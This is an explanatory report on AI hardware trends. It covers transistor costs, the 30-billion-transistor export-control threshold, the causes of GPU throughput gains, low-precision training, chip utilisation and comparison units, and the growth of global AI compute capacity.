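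Many people in the industry believe that transistors stopped getting cheaper with the 28 nm generation, which reached the market in 2011. Zvi Or-Bach argued this in *Moore's Law Has Stopped at 28nm!* (2014), published by Design & Reuse. He runs a company that develops stacked chips and would benefit if he were right, but others with less to gain have agreed. Or-Bach later quoted Milind Shah of Google, who told engineers at a 2023 conference that the cost per transistor had stayed flat in every generation since 28 nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's data show a slight increase.

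Flamm collected earlier evidence. A marketing director at Samsung, which makes chips for other companies, admitted in 2015 that its 14 nm transistors cost more than the previous generation's. NVIDIA and AMD publicly complained about the prices they were paying. Both skipped the 20 nm generation for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm for five years, which is hard to explain if the newer transistors were much cheaper.

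Intel disagreed. Holt, who ran its manufacturing, accepted that the cost of silicon per square millimetre was rising at an accelerating rate, but argued that density had risen even faster. By Flamm's reading of Intel's charts, the cost per square millimetre rose 29% between the 22 nm and 14 nm processes, while the cost per transistor fell 38%.

Flamm doubted these numbers because Intel had revised its own historical figures. In 2012 it showed investors that transistor costs had fallen about 30% per year in the mid-2000s and more slowly after 2007. In 2015 it showed costs falling only 12–18% per year in the mid-2000s, with a faster decline at 14 nm. Flamm thought Intel had probably stopped dividing the area of real chips by their transistor counts and switched to a theoretical area per transistor, which leaves out the extra space that wiring needs.

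Both sides could still be right. Holt was talking about manufacturing costs at a company that made its own chips in enormous numbers, while NVIDIA and AMD were talking about the prices they paid other companies to make theirs. Some of the industry charts probably also include the cost of designing a chip, which has risen steeply and adds most to the cost of each chip when a company makes few copies.

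Recent estimates also depend on the method. Live in the Future, a website that compiled wafer prices from press reports and consultants, calculates that a billion transistors cost $2.77 at 28 nm and $0.97 at 3 nm, a fall of about 9% per year. These rough figures assume that the whole chip is as dense as the process allows, but real chips are less dense. Using the same wafer prices with the actual densities of NVIDIA's chips gives about $2.60 per billion transistors for the P100, $2.30 for the H100 and $1.35 for Rubin. By this measure, the cost changed little from 2016 to 2022 and then fell, with an average decline of about 6% per year over the decade. None of these figures includes the cost of defective dies, packaging or memory.

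TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, is only about 1.15 times as dense as its 3 nm process N3E, so its transistors are cheaper only if a wafer costs less than 15% more. A widely repeated rumour put the price at $30,000 per wafer, against about $20,000 for 3 nm, which would make each transistor 30% more expensive. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, thought this was too high for customers who order in volume, and noted that earlier rumours about 3 nm prices had also been too high. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a later report of a 10–20% increase. If that report is right, a 2 nm transistor costs within about 4% of a 3 nm one. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* says TSMC may charge up to $45,000 per wafer for A16, but the rumours about N2 are a good reason not to rely on that figure yet.

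### A threshold of 30 billion transistors

Transistor counts have one clear advantage, which is that outsiders can check them. The US government relied on this in January 2025.

US export controls restrict AI chips according to their performance, but a company such as TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, often can't tell how well a chip will perform. Its contracts may forbid it to study the design, and performance is hard to work out even from the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, worried that front companies were lying to manufacturers about what they had ordered. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore relies on the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which are easier to verify. The manufacturer knows which process it used, and it can establish the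 transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

Under the rule, officials presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14 nm or more advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip. An exporter can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer has approved or authorised status. Otherwise the manufacturer, or an approved packaging company, must attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the manufacturer packages the chip itself, it must do so outside Macau and a list of restricted countries that includes China. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. By NVIDIA's counts, the P100 and V100 have fewer than 30 billion transistors, and everything from the A100 onwards has more.

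The bureau counts transistors per package, because otherwise a customer could order several small dies and have another company join them into a powerful chip. The official count is the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, not the actual number on the die. At the density Live in the Future gives for TSMC's 5 nm process, a die the size of the H100 would count as about 139 billion transistors, while NVIDIA reports 80 billion. The method is crude, but it doesn't require access to the chip's design.

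A fixed transistor-count threshold also covers smaller chips as density improves. By the same website's estimates, 30 billion transistors take up 175 mm² at 5 nm and 84 mm² at 2 nm.

The bureau already knew that transistor counts track performance only loosely. In 2023 it told manufacturers to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also reach the restricted level of performance. A loose relationship is good enough for the lower threshold, which is used to clear chips that are very unlikely to be powerful AI chips.

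Transistor counts are too loose a measure of training compute for forecasting. They are public, and nobody seriously disputes NVIDIA's, but they don't show how many of the transistors do arithmetic or how much arithmetic each one does. They also miss most of the growth that forecasters care about. From the H100 to Rubin, the count per package rose 4.2-fold in four years. At Epoch AI's estimate of 5× per year, the training compute of leading language models grows 625-fold over four years, so about 150-fold growth has to come from something other than transistors per package.

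## Why chip throughput has risen faster than transistor counts

NVIDIA's Rubin has 22 times as many transistors as its 2016 P100, but about 1,650 times the peak throughput. Part of the gap exists because designers have found ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Much of the rest comes from measuring throughput on far less precise numbers. The P100's highest figure is for 16-bit numbers, while Rubin's is for 4-bit numbers. A forecaster has to separate the two effects, because designers can't keep reducing the number of bits indefinitely.

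### Getting more arithmetic from each transistor

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to determine which operations to perform. It predicts which instructions will come next, starts them early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally, gives the example of an ARM processor that uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, although a 16-bit addition needs only 0.032 picojoules.

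GPUs omit the circuits that predict a program's next instructions and use the space for thousands of simple arithmetic units. Large groups of these units carry out the same instruction on different numbers. This suits neural networks, which rely on matrix multiplication, because a matrix multiplication consists of many independent sums. The H100 has up to 16,896 units for 32-bit arithmetic, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so at just under 2 billion cycles per second the chip reaches 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

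The same chip reaches 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, mainly because it also has matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. Even a GPU has to fetch and decode each instruction, then fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction, however much arithmetic the instruction does, so NVIDIA introduced instructions that do more arithmetic. The energy figures below are for an old 45 nm manufacturing process.

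| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The matrix instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third. Each of the 16 entries takes four multiplications and four additions, which makes 128 operations for one instruction fetch. The V100 introduced this instruction in 2017, and later chips multiply larger matrices at once.

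AMD's history suggests that matrix units greatly increase throughput. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's V100 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's best data-centre chip of 2017 at 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was slightly faster than NVIDIA's.

Google's TPUs use a related design called a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip reads a number from memory once and uses it many times.

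Narrower numbers need smaller multipliers. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so two 8-bit numbers need 64 one-bit products and two 4-bit numbers need 16. Halving the width therefore removes about three quarters of the multiplier, whereas adders shrink only in proportion to the width. Dally lists an area of 3,495 square micrometres for a 32-bit integer multiplier and 282 for an 8-bit one. The larger is about 12 times the size of the smaller, compared with the 16 times expected if area scaled with the square of the width.

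Floating-point multipliers follow the rule even more closely. To multiply two floating-point numbers, the chip multiplies their significant bits but only adds their exponents. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant bits and a 16-bit number has 11. The rule predicts that the 32-bit multiplier will be (24/11)² = 4.8 times as large as the 16-bit one, and Dally's areas give a ratio of 4.7.

In practice, halving the width of the numbers usually doubles a chip's listed throughput instead of quadrupling it. This is probably because the chip also has to move the numbers around, and the wiring this takes is proportional to their width. Wires that carry one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit numbers, but not four.

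Chips can also skip multiplications by zero. Since the A100, NVIDIA's matrix units can do this when at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Developers train a model, set the two parameters closest to zero in each group of four to zero, and train a little more so that the others compensate. The chip then stores only the remaining parameters and their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs.

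Skipping zeros doubles a chip's theoretical peak throughput. NVIDIA's headline 16-bit figure for the H100 is 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, twice its dense throughput, which is the speed without skipping. The H100's dense 8-bit figure happens to be the same as this headline figure. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says nobody uses the feature. Skipping zeros is also better suited to running a finished model than to training one, because developers don't find out which parameters they can drop until after training.

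Some gains come from using more silicon, as with the B200's second die, or more electricity. The rated power of NVIDIA's top data-centre chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, but extra power explains only a small part of the growth in throughput. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the fastest chip of each year, 16-bit throughput grew 1.69× per year and throughput per watt grew 1.55×.

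### How much of the gain survives at a fixed format

The table gives each chip's dense peak throughput, in 10^12 FLOP/s, for the floating-point formats that its matrix units support. The P100 has no matrix units, so its figure is for its ordinary units.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor | FLOP/s per transistor, narrowest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | – | – | 1,400 | 1,400 |
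| V100 | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | – | – | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 12,400 | 24,700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 48,100 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 11,900 | 104,200 |

The first two throughput figures come from Dally. The A100's is his figure of 1,248 × 10^12 operations per second for 8-bit integers with zeros skipped, halved once to remove the gain from skipping zeros and again for the wider numbers. For the B200, the table starts from NVIDIA's 4-bit figure and halves it for each doubling of width. NVIDIA lists all three figures for Rubin, which is now on sale. Rubin's headline figure of 50,000 × 10^12 operations per second is again with zeros skipped.

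Throughput rose 1,650-fold from the P100 to Rubin, doubling every 11 months, but at a fixed 16-bit precision it rose only 189-fold, doubling every 16 months. The transistor count grew 22-fold, so each transistor in Rubin does 8.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as one in the P100.

Nearly all of the gain in 16-bit throughput per transistor came in two steps, 4.3-fold from the V100's matrix units and another 2.1-fold from the H100. The ratio has fallen slightly since then, as transistor counts grew 4.2-fold from the H100 to Rubin while 16-bit throughput grew 4.0-fold. Since 2022, throughput has therefore outgrown transistor counts only in formats narrower than 16 bits.

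The 16-bit figures understate Rubin's gains a little, because NVIDIA appears to have given more of the chip to narrow formats. Rubin's 8-bit floating-point throughput is 4.4 times its 16-bit throughput, compared with the usual ratio of 2. Wccftech lists its 8-bit integer throughput at only 0.25 × 10^15 operations per second, an eighth of the H100's. Rubin's ordinary 64-bit units, which scientists use for simulations, are no faster than the H100's despite the extra transistors.

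A forecaster comparing the H100 with Rubin could correctly report very different changes in throughput, depending on the number format. Throughput grew 4.0-fold for 16-bit floating point, 8.8-fold for 8-bit floating point and 17.7-fold when each chip uses its narrowest format, but it fell by seven eighths for 8-bit integers.

### NVIDIA's own breakdown

Dally said at a 2023 conference that the performance of a single NVIDIA chip had grown 1,000-fold in ten years, and he split the gain into four factors. In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) extended the comparison to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, and reported a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years.

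| Source of gain | To the H100 | To Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Second die | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

The transcript of the 2026 lecture doesn't give a number for instructions. The 13 is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other factors.

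The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 × 10^12 operations per second, and the H100 can do about 4,000 × 10^12 when it skips zeros, a 1,015-fold increase. But these are a vendor's peak figures for running models, and they compare 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100. For training without skipped zeros, the gain is about 500-fold at most.

The estimate of the total gain is more reliable than the estimates of how much each cause contributed. Dally credits number formats with a factor of 4 for most halvings of the width, because the multiplier then needs about a quarter of the energy. NVIDIA's own specifications mostly show throughput doubling with each halving. By that measure, going from 32 to 8 bits raised throughput 4×, not 16×, and other changes must account for the rest of the gain.

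Having more transistors probably explains part of the rise in throughput. The count rose 5.2-fold between the P100 and the H100 alone, yet Dally credits manufacturing with only a 2.5-fold gain over the whole decade. He explained in 2026 that he measures manufacturing's contribution by performance per watt, so his figure leaves out much of the benefit of having more transistors. His table therefore doesn't show that transistors hardly mattered, especially since the matrix units are made of them.

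People often call this kind of growth Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A 2024 statement of the law put the gain at 1,000-fold in eight years, from the P100's 19 × 10^12 FLOP/s to the B200's 20,000 × 10^12. The B200 figure is for 4-bit operations and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Dividing by 2 for the skipped operations and by 4 for the 4-bit format leaves a gain of about 130-fold.

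### The record since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected data on 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, mainly from NVIDIA's documents. For each measure, they estimated a constant growth rate by fitting a straight line to its logarithm over time. For the main results, they used peak throughput without the speedup from skipping zeros. They counted a package with two dies as one chip.

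| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput | 1.62× | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit throughput | 1.51× | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit throughput, chips with many 64-bit units | 1.40× | 2.05 years |
| 64-bit throughput, chips with few | 1.20× | 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 1.23× | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.23× | 3.41 years |
| Rated power | 1.05× | 15 years |

Throughput has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its main memory, so chips are increasingly likely to have to wait for data. Using fewer bits per number also helps with this, because the same bandwidth can then carry more numbers.

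The 16-bit throughput of each year's fastest chip grew 1.69× per year, only slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

Epoch AI estimates much slower growth in 16-bit throughput, 1.36× per year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI covers many more kinds of chips, and it tracks matrix units separately from ordinary ones. The MIT team combines both types of unit, on the grounds that they compete for the same space on the chip.

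Combining number formats in one series makes sense for a history of what buyers could get, but it adds one-time jumps to the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units made chips about ten times faster. The MIT team's 16-bit series includes this whole jump because it uses 32-bit figures for chips from before 2016, which had no faster way to do 16-bit arithmetic. Its 32-bit series also changes format in 2020, when it starts using figures for matrix units that work with TF32, a format with only 19 bits.

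For a forecast, I would start from something closer to Epoch AI's rate.

Throughput at 16-bit precision grew 1.47× per year from the V100 to Rubin, a period when every chip had matrix units, and 1.42× per year from the H100 to Rubin.

### How few bits can training use?

A narrow number format speeds up training only if the model still learns, and rounding is the main obstacle. Near the value 1, a standard 16-bit number can change only in steps of about 0.001. Adding 0.0001 therefore leaves it unchanged, and thousands of such small improvements can be lost. Developers therefore keep a copy of each parameter in a wider format and use narrow numbers mainly for the matrix multiplications.

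Four bits allow only 16 codes. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover a useful range, every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. If the largest number in a group is 0.06, a scale factor of about 0.01 lets the chip store it as 6, while 0.024 becomes 2.4 and rounds to 2. The shared factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits.

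Choosing a scale that cuts off a few unusually large numbers also helps, because the available values then fit the rest more closely. Dally (2026) says this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

Training with 8-bit numbers works at large scale. DeepSeek used them for most of the matrix multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3, and in its tests on smaller models the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. Although chips can process 8-bit numbers faster, DeepSeek achieved about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, less than the roughly 4 × 10^14 that Meta got from similar chips with 16-bit numbers. The two models had very different designs, and DeepSeek's export chips had slower connections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number format.

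The evidence for 4-bit training is thinner. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit run. Benchmark scores were similar, but the loss ended about 1.5% higher, and the team had to keep some layers in 16-bit. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, making up a 1.5% difference in loss takes about a third more compute. If 4-bit numbers doubled training speed, the net gain would be only about 1.5×.

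NVIDIA expects developers to train with narrow number formats, such as 8-bit and 4-bit. It projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips. Rubin's 16-bit throughput is only 1.6 times Blackwell's, while its 8-bit and 4-bit throughput is 3.5 times as high, so the projection makes little sense for 16-bit training.

### Which gains can happen again?

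Matrix units spread the energy overhead of each instruction over many operations, and most of the possible savings from this have already been achieved. Dally (2026) puts the remaining overhead at about 11%, so eliminating it would save little more than a tenth of the energy.

Number formats can still shrink, but only two halvings separate 4 bits from 1 bit. If each group of 16 numbers still needed an 8-bit scale factor, the average width per number, including the scale factor, would fall from 4.5 bits to 2.5 and then 1.5, cutting data movement threefold instead of fourfold. Dally thinks chips can go well below 4 bits and notes that clever coding can average less than 1 bit per number, but he admits that the easy steps have been taken. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that widths can keep shrinking, and doubt that throughput will keep growing at its past rate.

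Reducing the energy used for arithmetic also helps less as other operations take up a larger share of the total. In an experimental chip that Dally describes, arithmetic used 47% of the energy and most of the rest went into moving data. Even if arithmetic had used no energy, the chip's efficiency would not have doubled.

NVIDIA could skip more zeros by requiring fewer non-zero parameters in each group, but this would affect training compute only if developers used it during training. Designers can move silicon from wide number formats to narrow ones only until little silicon is left in the wide formats. They can keep adding transistors, dies and power for longer, but each addition costs money, and transistor density is growing more slowly than it used to. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's view that every new processor now needs fresh inventions.

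These limits make a large difference to a ten-year forecast. Extending the 2022–2026 growth in each chip's narrowest format gives a 1,300-fold increase in throughput per chip, while the 16-bit trend gives a 33-fold increase. Two more halvings of the format's width, each with the usual doubling of throughput, would raise the 16-bit forecast to about 130-fold, a tenth of the first forecast. The 8-bit trend gives a 230-fold increase, but it includes Rubin's shift of silicon towards narrow formats, which NVIDIA can't repeat many times.

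Chip throughput has grown far less than training compute, even by the measure that shows the largest gain. Dally (2026) estimates that the compute needed to train a leading model grew 10 million-fold between 2012 and 2024. A 5,000-fold gain per chip explains part of that growth, and developers got the remaining factor of 2,000 by using many more chips at once.

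## Comparing unlike chips: standard units, memory and utilisation

Training compute has grown partly because developers use many more chips, so forecasters want to know the total computing power of the world's chips. They can't work this out by counting chips, because chips differ too much. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled because a larger share were newer, faster models. The differences between companies are even larger. By Epoch AI's figures, one AMD MI300X has the same peak throughput as about nine H20s, the weakened chip that NVIDIA designed for China.

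### Two common units

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a chip's peak throughput, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. NVIDIA's B200 can do 5,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same, 2,500 × 16 = 40,000. Multiplying by bit length cancels out the speedup from using shorter numbers. US export controls use TPP to decide which chips to restrict. Epoch AI adds up the chips sold in a quarter by multiplying each model's TPP by the number of units sold.

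The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is easier to picture. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit throughput by that of an H100. It uses 8-bit throughput because Epoch AI understands that the major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and running models. A B200 therefore counts as 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.5 H100e, and Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3.

This calculation depends on the version of the B200. The figure of 5,000 is for the version in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, which Epoch AI says is rated 10% higher than the standalone chip. The standalone B200 is worth about 2.3 H100e.

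The number format makes little difference as long as halving its width doubles the throughput. This holds for chips from the A100 to the B200, but not for Rubin, because NVIDIA devoted more of that chip to narrow formats.

| Chip | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits | H100e in each chip's narrowest floating-point format | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
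| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15,800 | 15,800 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 64,000 | 140,000 |

One Rubin counts as 13, 28 or 112 A100s, depending on which column is used. The A100's 8-bit figures are for integers because it has no 8-bit floating-point format.

The choice of number format will matter more as Rubin sales grow, because each Rubin adds 8.8 H100e to a total measured at 8 bits but 4.0 to one measured at 16 bits. The 8-bit total will therefore rise faster, even if some developers still train with 16-bit numbers.

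### Waiting for memory, other chips and repairs

A chip can do arithmetic only on numbers it has read from memory. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends roofline analysis to find whether memory or arithmetic limits a given job. The method compares the number of operations the job does on each byte it reads with the number the chip would have to do to run at full speed. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it would have to do about 590 operations on each byte. If the job does fewer than that, memory is the limit.

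Pre-training does many operations for each byte read from memory, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens. Generating text does far fewer, because a model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all the active parameters again for every token. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per token. With a single user, the chip therefore does 2 operations per byte instead of the 590 needed for peak throughput, and reaches about 0.3% of that peak.

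Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for every user. In principle, about 300 simultaneous users would keep an H100 fully busy. But the model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token in each user's text, and has to read it back for every new token. Users with different texts can't share a cache. When the texts are long, the caches fill the memory and take up most of the reading time, and the arithmetic units sit idle.

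Counting chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) can leave out large differences in memory. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100, so it counts as 1 H100e. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and 43% more memory bandwidth, which makes it a much better chip for long texts.

Memory size also determines how many chips a model needs. Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* says that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.4 terabytes after compression. The parameters alone would fill 18 H100s, 10 H200s or 6 B300s.

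Once a model or its training data is spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange results. Usually, groups of chips work on different pieces of text and then average the parameter changes each group has calculated. A group that finishes early has to wait for the others. The connections are also slow compared with memory. SemiAnalysis lists 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 trillion bytes per second, for the B300's link to the wider network. A B200 reads its own memory 80 times as fast. NVIDIA's larger systems join 72 chips with much faster links, which keeps more of the traffic off the slow network.

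Failures also interrupt large runs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware faults. The cluster still did useful work more than 90% of the time, because Meta saved the model's state regularly and restarted quickly. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

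### What utilisation measures

For a training run, utilisation combines all these losses in one number:

utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Training a dense model requires about 6 operations per parameter per token, but the chips can perform more than this. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it recalculates everything, the chips do 8 operations per parameter per token, but only 6 count towards utilisation. A run whose chips work at 53% of their peak then has a utilisation of 40%.

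The result also depends on which peak the formula uses. The DeepSeek-V3 run, which mostly used 8-bit numbers, reached 34% of its chips' 16-bit peak but only 17% of their 8-bit peak. Measuring DeepSeek's capacity in H100e at 8 bits and assuming the usual 40% utilisation would overestimate the run's training compute by more than a factor of two.

Utilisation also depends on which hours are included. Meta reported utilisation for periods when the run was working normally. It also published a total of 30.84 million chip-hours for the same model. Dividing the model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by those hours implies utilisation of 35%, which is lower than any of Meta's reported figures. Interruptions probably explain much of the gap.

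| Training run | Chips | Utilisation (16-bit peak) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405B | 8,192 H100s | 43% | reported, while running |
| Llama 3, 405B | 16,384 H100s | 41% | reported, while running |
| Llama 3, 405B, long texts | 16,384 H100s | 38% | reported, while running |
| Llama 3, 405B | total chip-hours | 35% | calculated |
| DeepSeek-V3 | total chip-hours | 34% | calculated |
| Olmo 3, 32B | total chip-hours, which seem to include tuning | 24% | calculated |

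When Meta doubled the number of chips, utilisation fell by only two percentage points. It fell because Meta kept the amount of text per step the same, so each group of chips had less work between exchanges of data.

The calculated figures are the better guide for estimating compute from chip-hours or calendar time. They suggest utilisation of about 35% for a well-run large project, but they come from models from 2024 and 2025, so they may be out of date.

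### Rating chips by the work they do

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index as an alternative to peak throughput for measuring inference (running a finished model). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents. Agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as reading files, running code and correcting mistakes, so the text they work with gets very long.

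In the calculation described by the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each simulated request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens. The number of requests a chip can handle depends on its arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, its connections to other chips, and the low-precision number formats it supports.

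On this index, a GB300, the version of the B300 in NVIDIA's large systems, rates about 8 times as high as an H200, though its peak 8-bit throughput is only about 2.5 times as high. The 8-bit peak doesn't reflect the GB300's larger and faster memory, its links to 71 other chips or its support for 4-bit numbers, all of which help with long texts.

The choice of measure changes the estimated growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6×, while their 8-bit peak throughput grew 2.6×. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, including the B300, made up 50% of the peak throughput by mid-2026 but about 73% of the agentic capacity. Per unit of peak throughput, they provided 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as the other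 chips.

Li gives a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1×, but this covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold. The model of chip performance could also be wrong. When Epoch AI compared it with real results for Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. The index leaves out how mature a chip's software is and how efficiently a particular AI model runs.

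An error of that size matters a lot for estimating how many agents the world can run. It matters less for the growth rate if older chips fall short by a similar amount. If the H200 falls short by less, perhaps because programmers have had longer to tune software for it, the true ratio between the two chips is less than 8 and capacity grew by less than 4.6×.

The gap between agentic capacity and peak throughput is also unreliable to extrapolate. Moving from Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, to Blackwell raised agentic capacity much more than peak throughput, but moving to Rubin should raise peak throughput more. Rubin's 8-bit peak is about 3.5 times that of a GB300, while its agentic capacity will be about 2.2 times as high by Epoch AI's model.

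### Why inference speed affects training

Measures of inference used to have little to do with training compute. Reinforcement learning has changed that, because the model has to run inference to generate the attempts at a task that it learns from.

Suppose a model generates attempts at 5% utilisation and trains on them at 40%. These percentages are invented, but generation is usually much less efficient than training. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. In chip time, however, generation takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units per token and training takes 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15, so generation accounts for about 73% of the time. The share is higher if developers discard some attempts before training.

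In this example, a chip with the same peak throughput but twice the generation speed would shorten training by 36%. A forecaster who looked only at peak throughput would expect no change. The same forecaster would overestimate the speedup from a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory, which would speed up only the learning.

The operation count also becomes a worse guide to cost, because two training runs with the same total compute can need very different numbers of chip-hours, depending on how much of the work is generation.

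Epoch AI's index still can't be used as a proxy for the speed of reinforcement learning. It covers agents with a long history and a short next step, whereas a model training on mathematics may write a long answer to a short question. Its caches then start much smaller, so memory is less of a constraint.

### How fast the world's capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly 6×, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips, since NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

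An earlier and widely quoted estimate was 3.3× per year, or a doubling every 7 months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, explains that it came from a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge that followed the launch of ChatGPT. One year of 6× growth and two of 2.5× average about 3.3× per year. Both estimates can be right for their periods, but the later one is a better starting point for a forecast because that launch was a one-time event. Over three years, 3.3× growth multiplies sales by 36 and 2.5× growth by 16.

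Epoch AI described the 3.3× figure as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock of all existing chips. The trend actually measured the flow of chips sold each quarter. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, but the two growth rates can differ for years after a surge in sales.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that companies installed 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024. If the stock was 100 units at the end of 2024, companies installed 200 units in 2025 and about 74 in 2024, which leaves about 26 units at the end of 2023. The stock therefore grew about 3.8× in 2024 and 3× in 2025. If installations grew 2.5× in 2026, the stock would grow 2.7×.

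The same reasoning suggests that agentic capacity won't keep growing 4.6× per year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agentic capacity of those sold a year earlier. Because sales are growing more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth rate will fall. (This 3.3× is unrelated to the older trend.)

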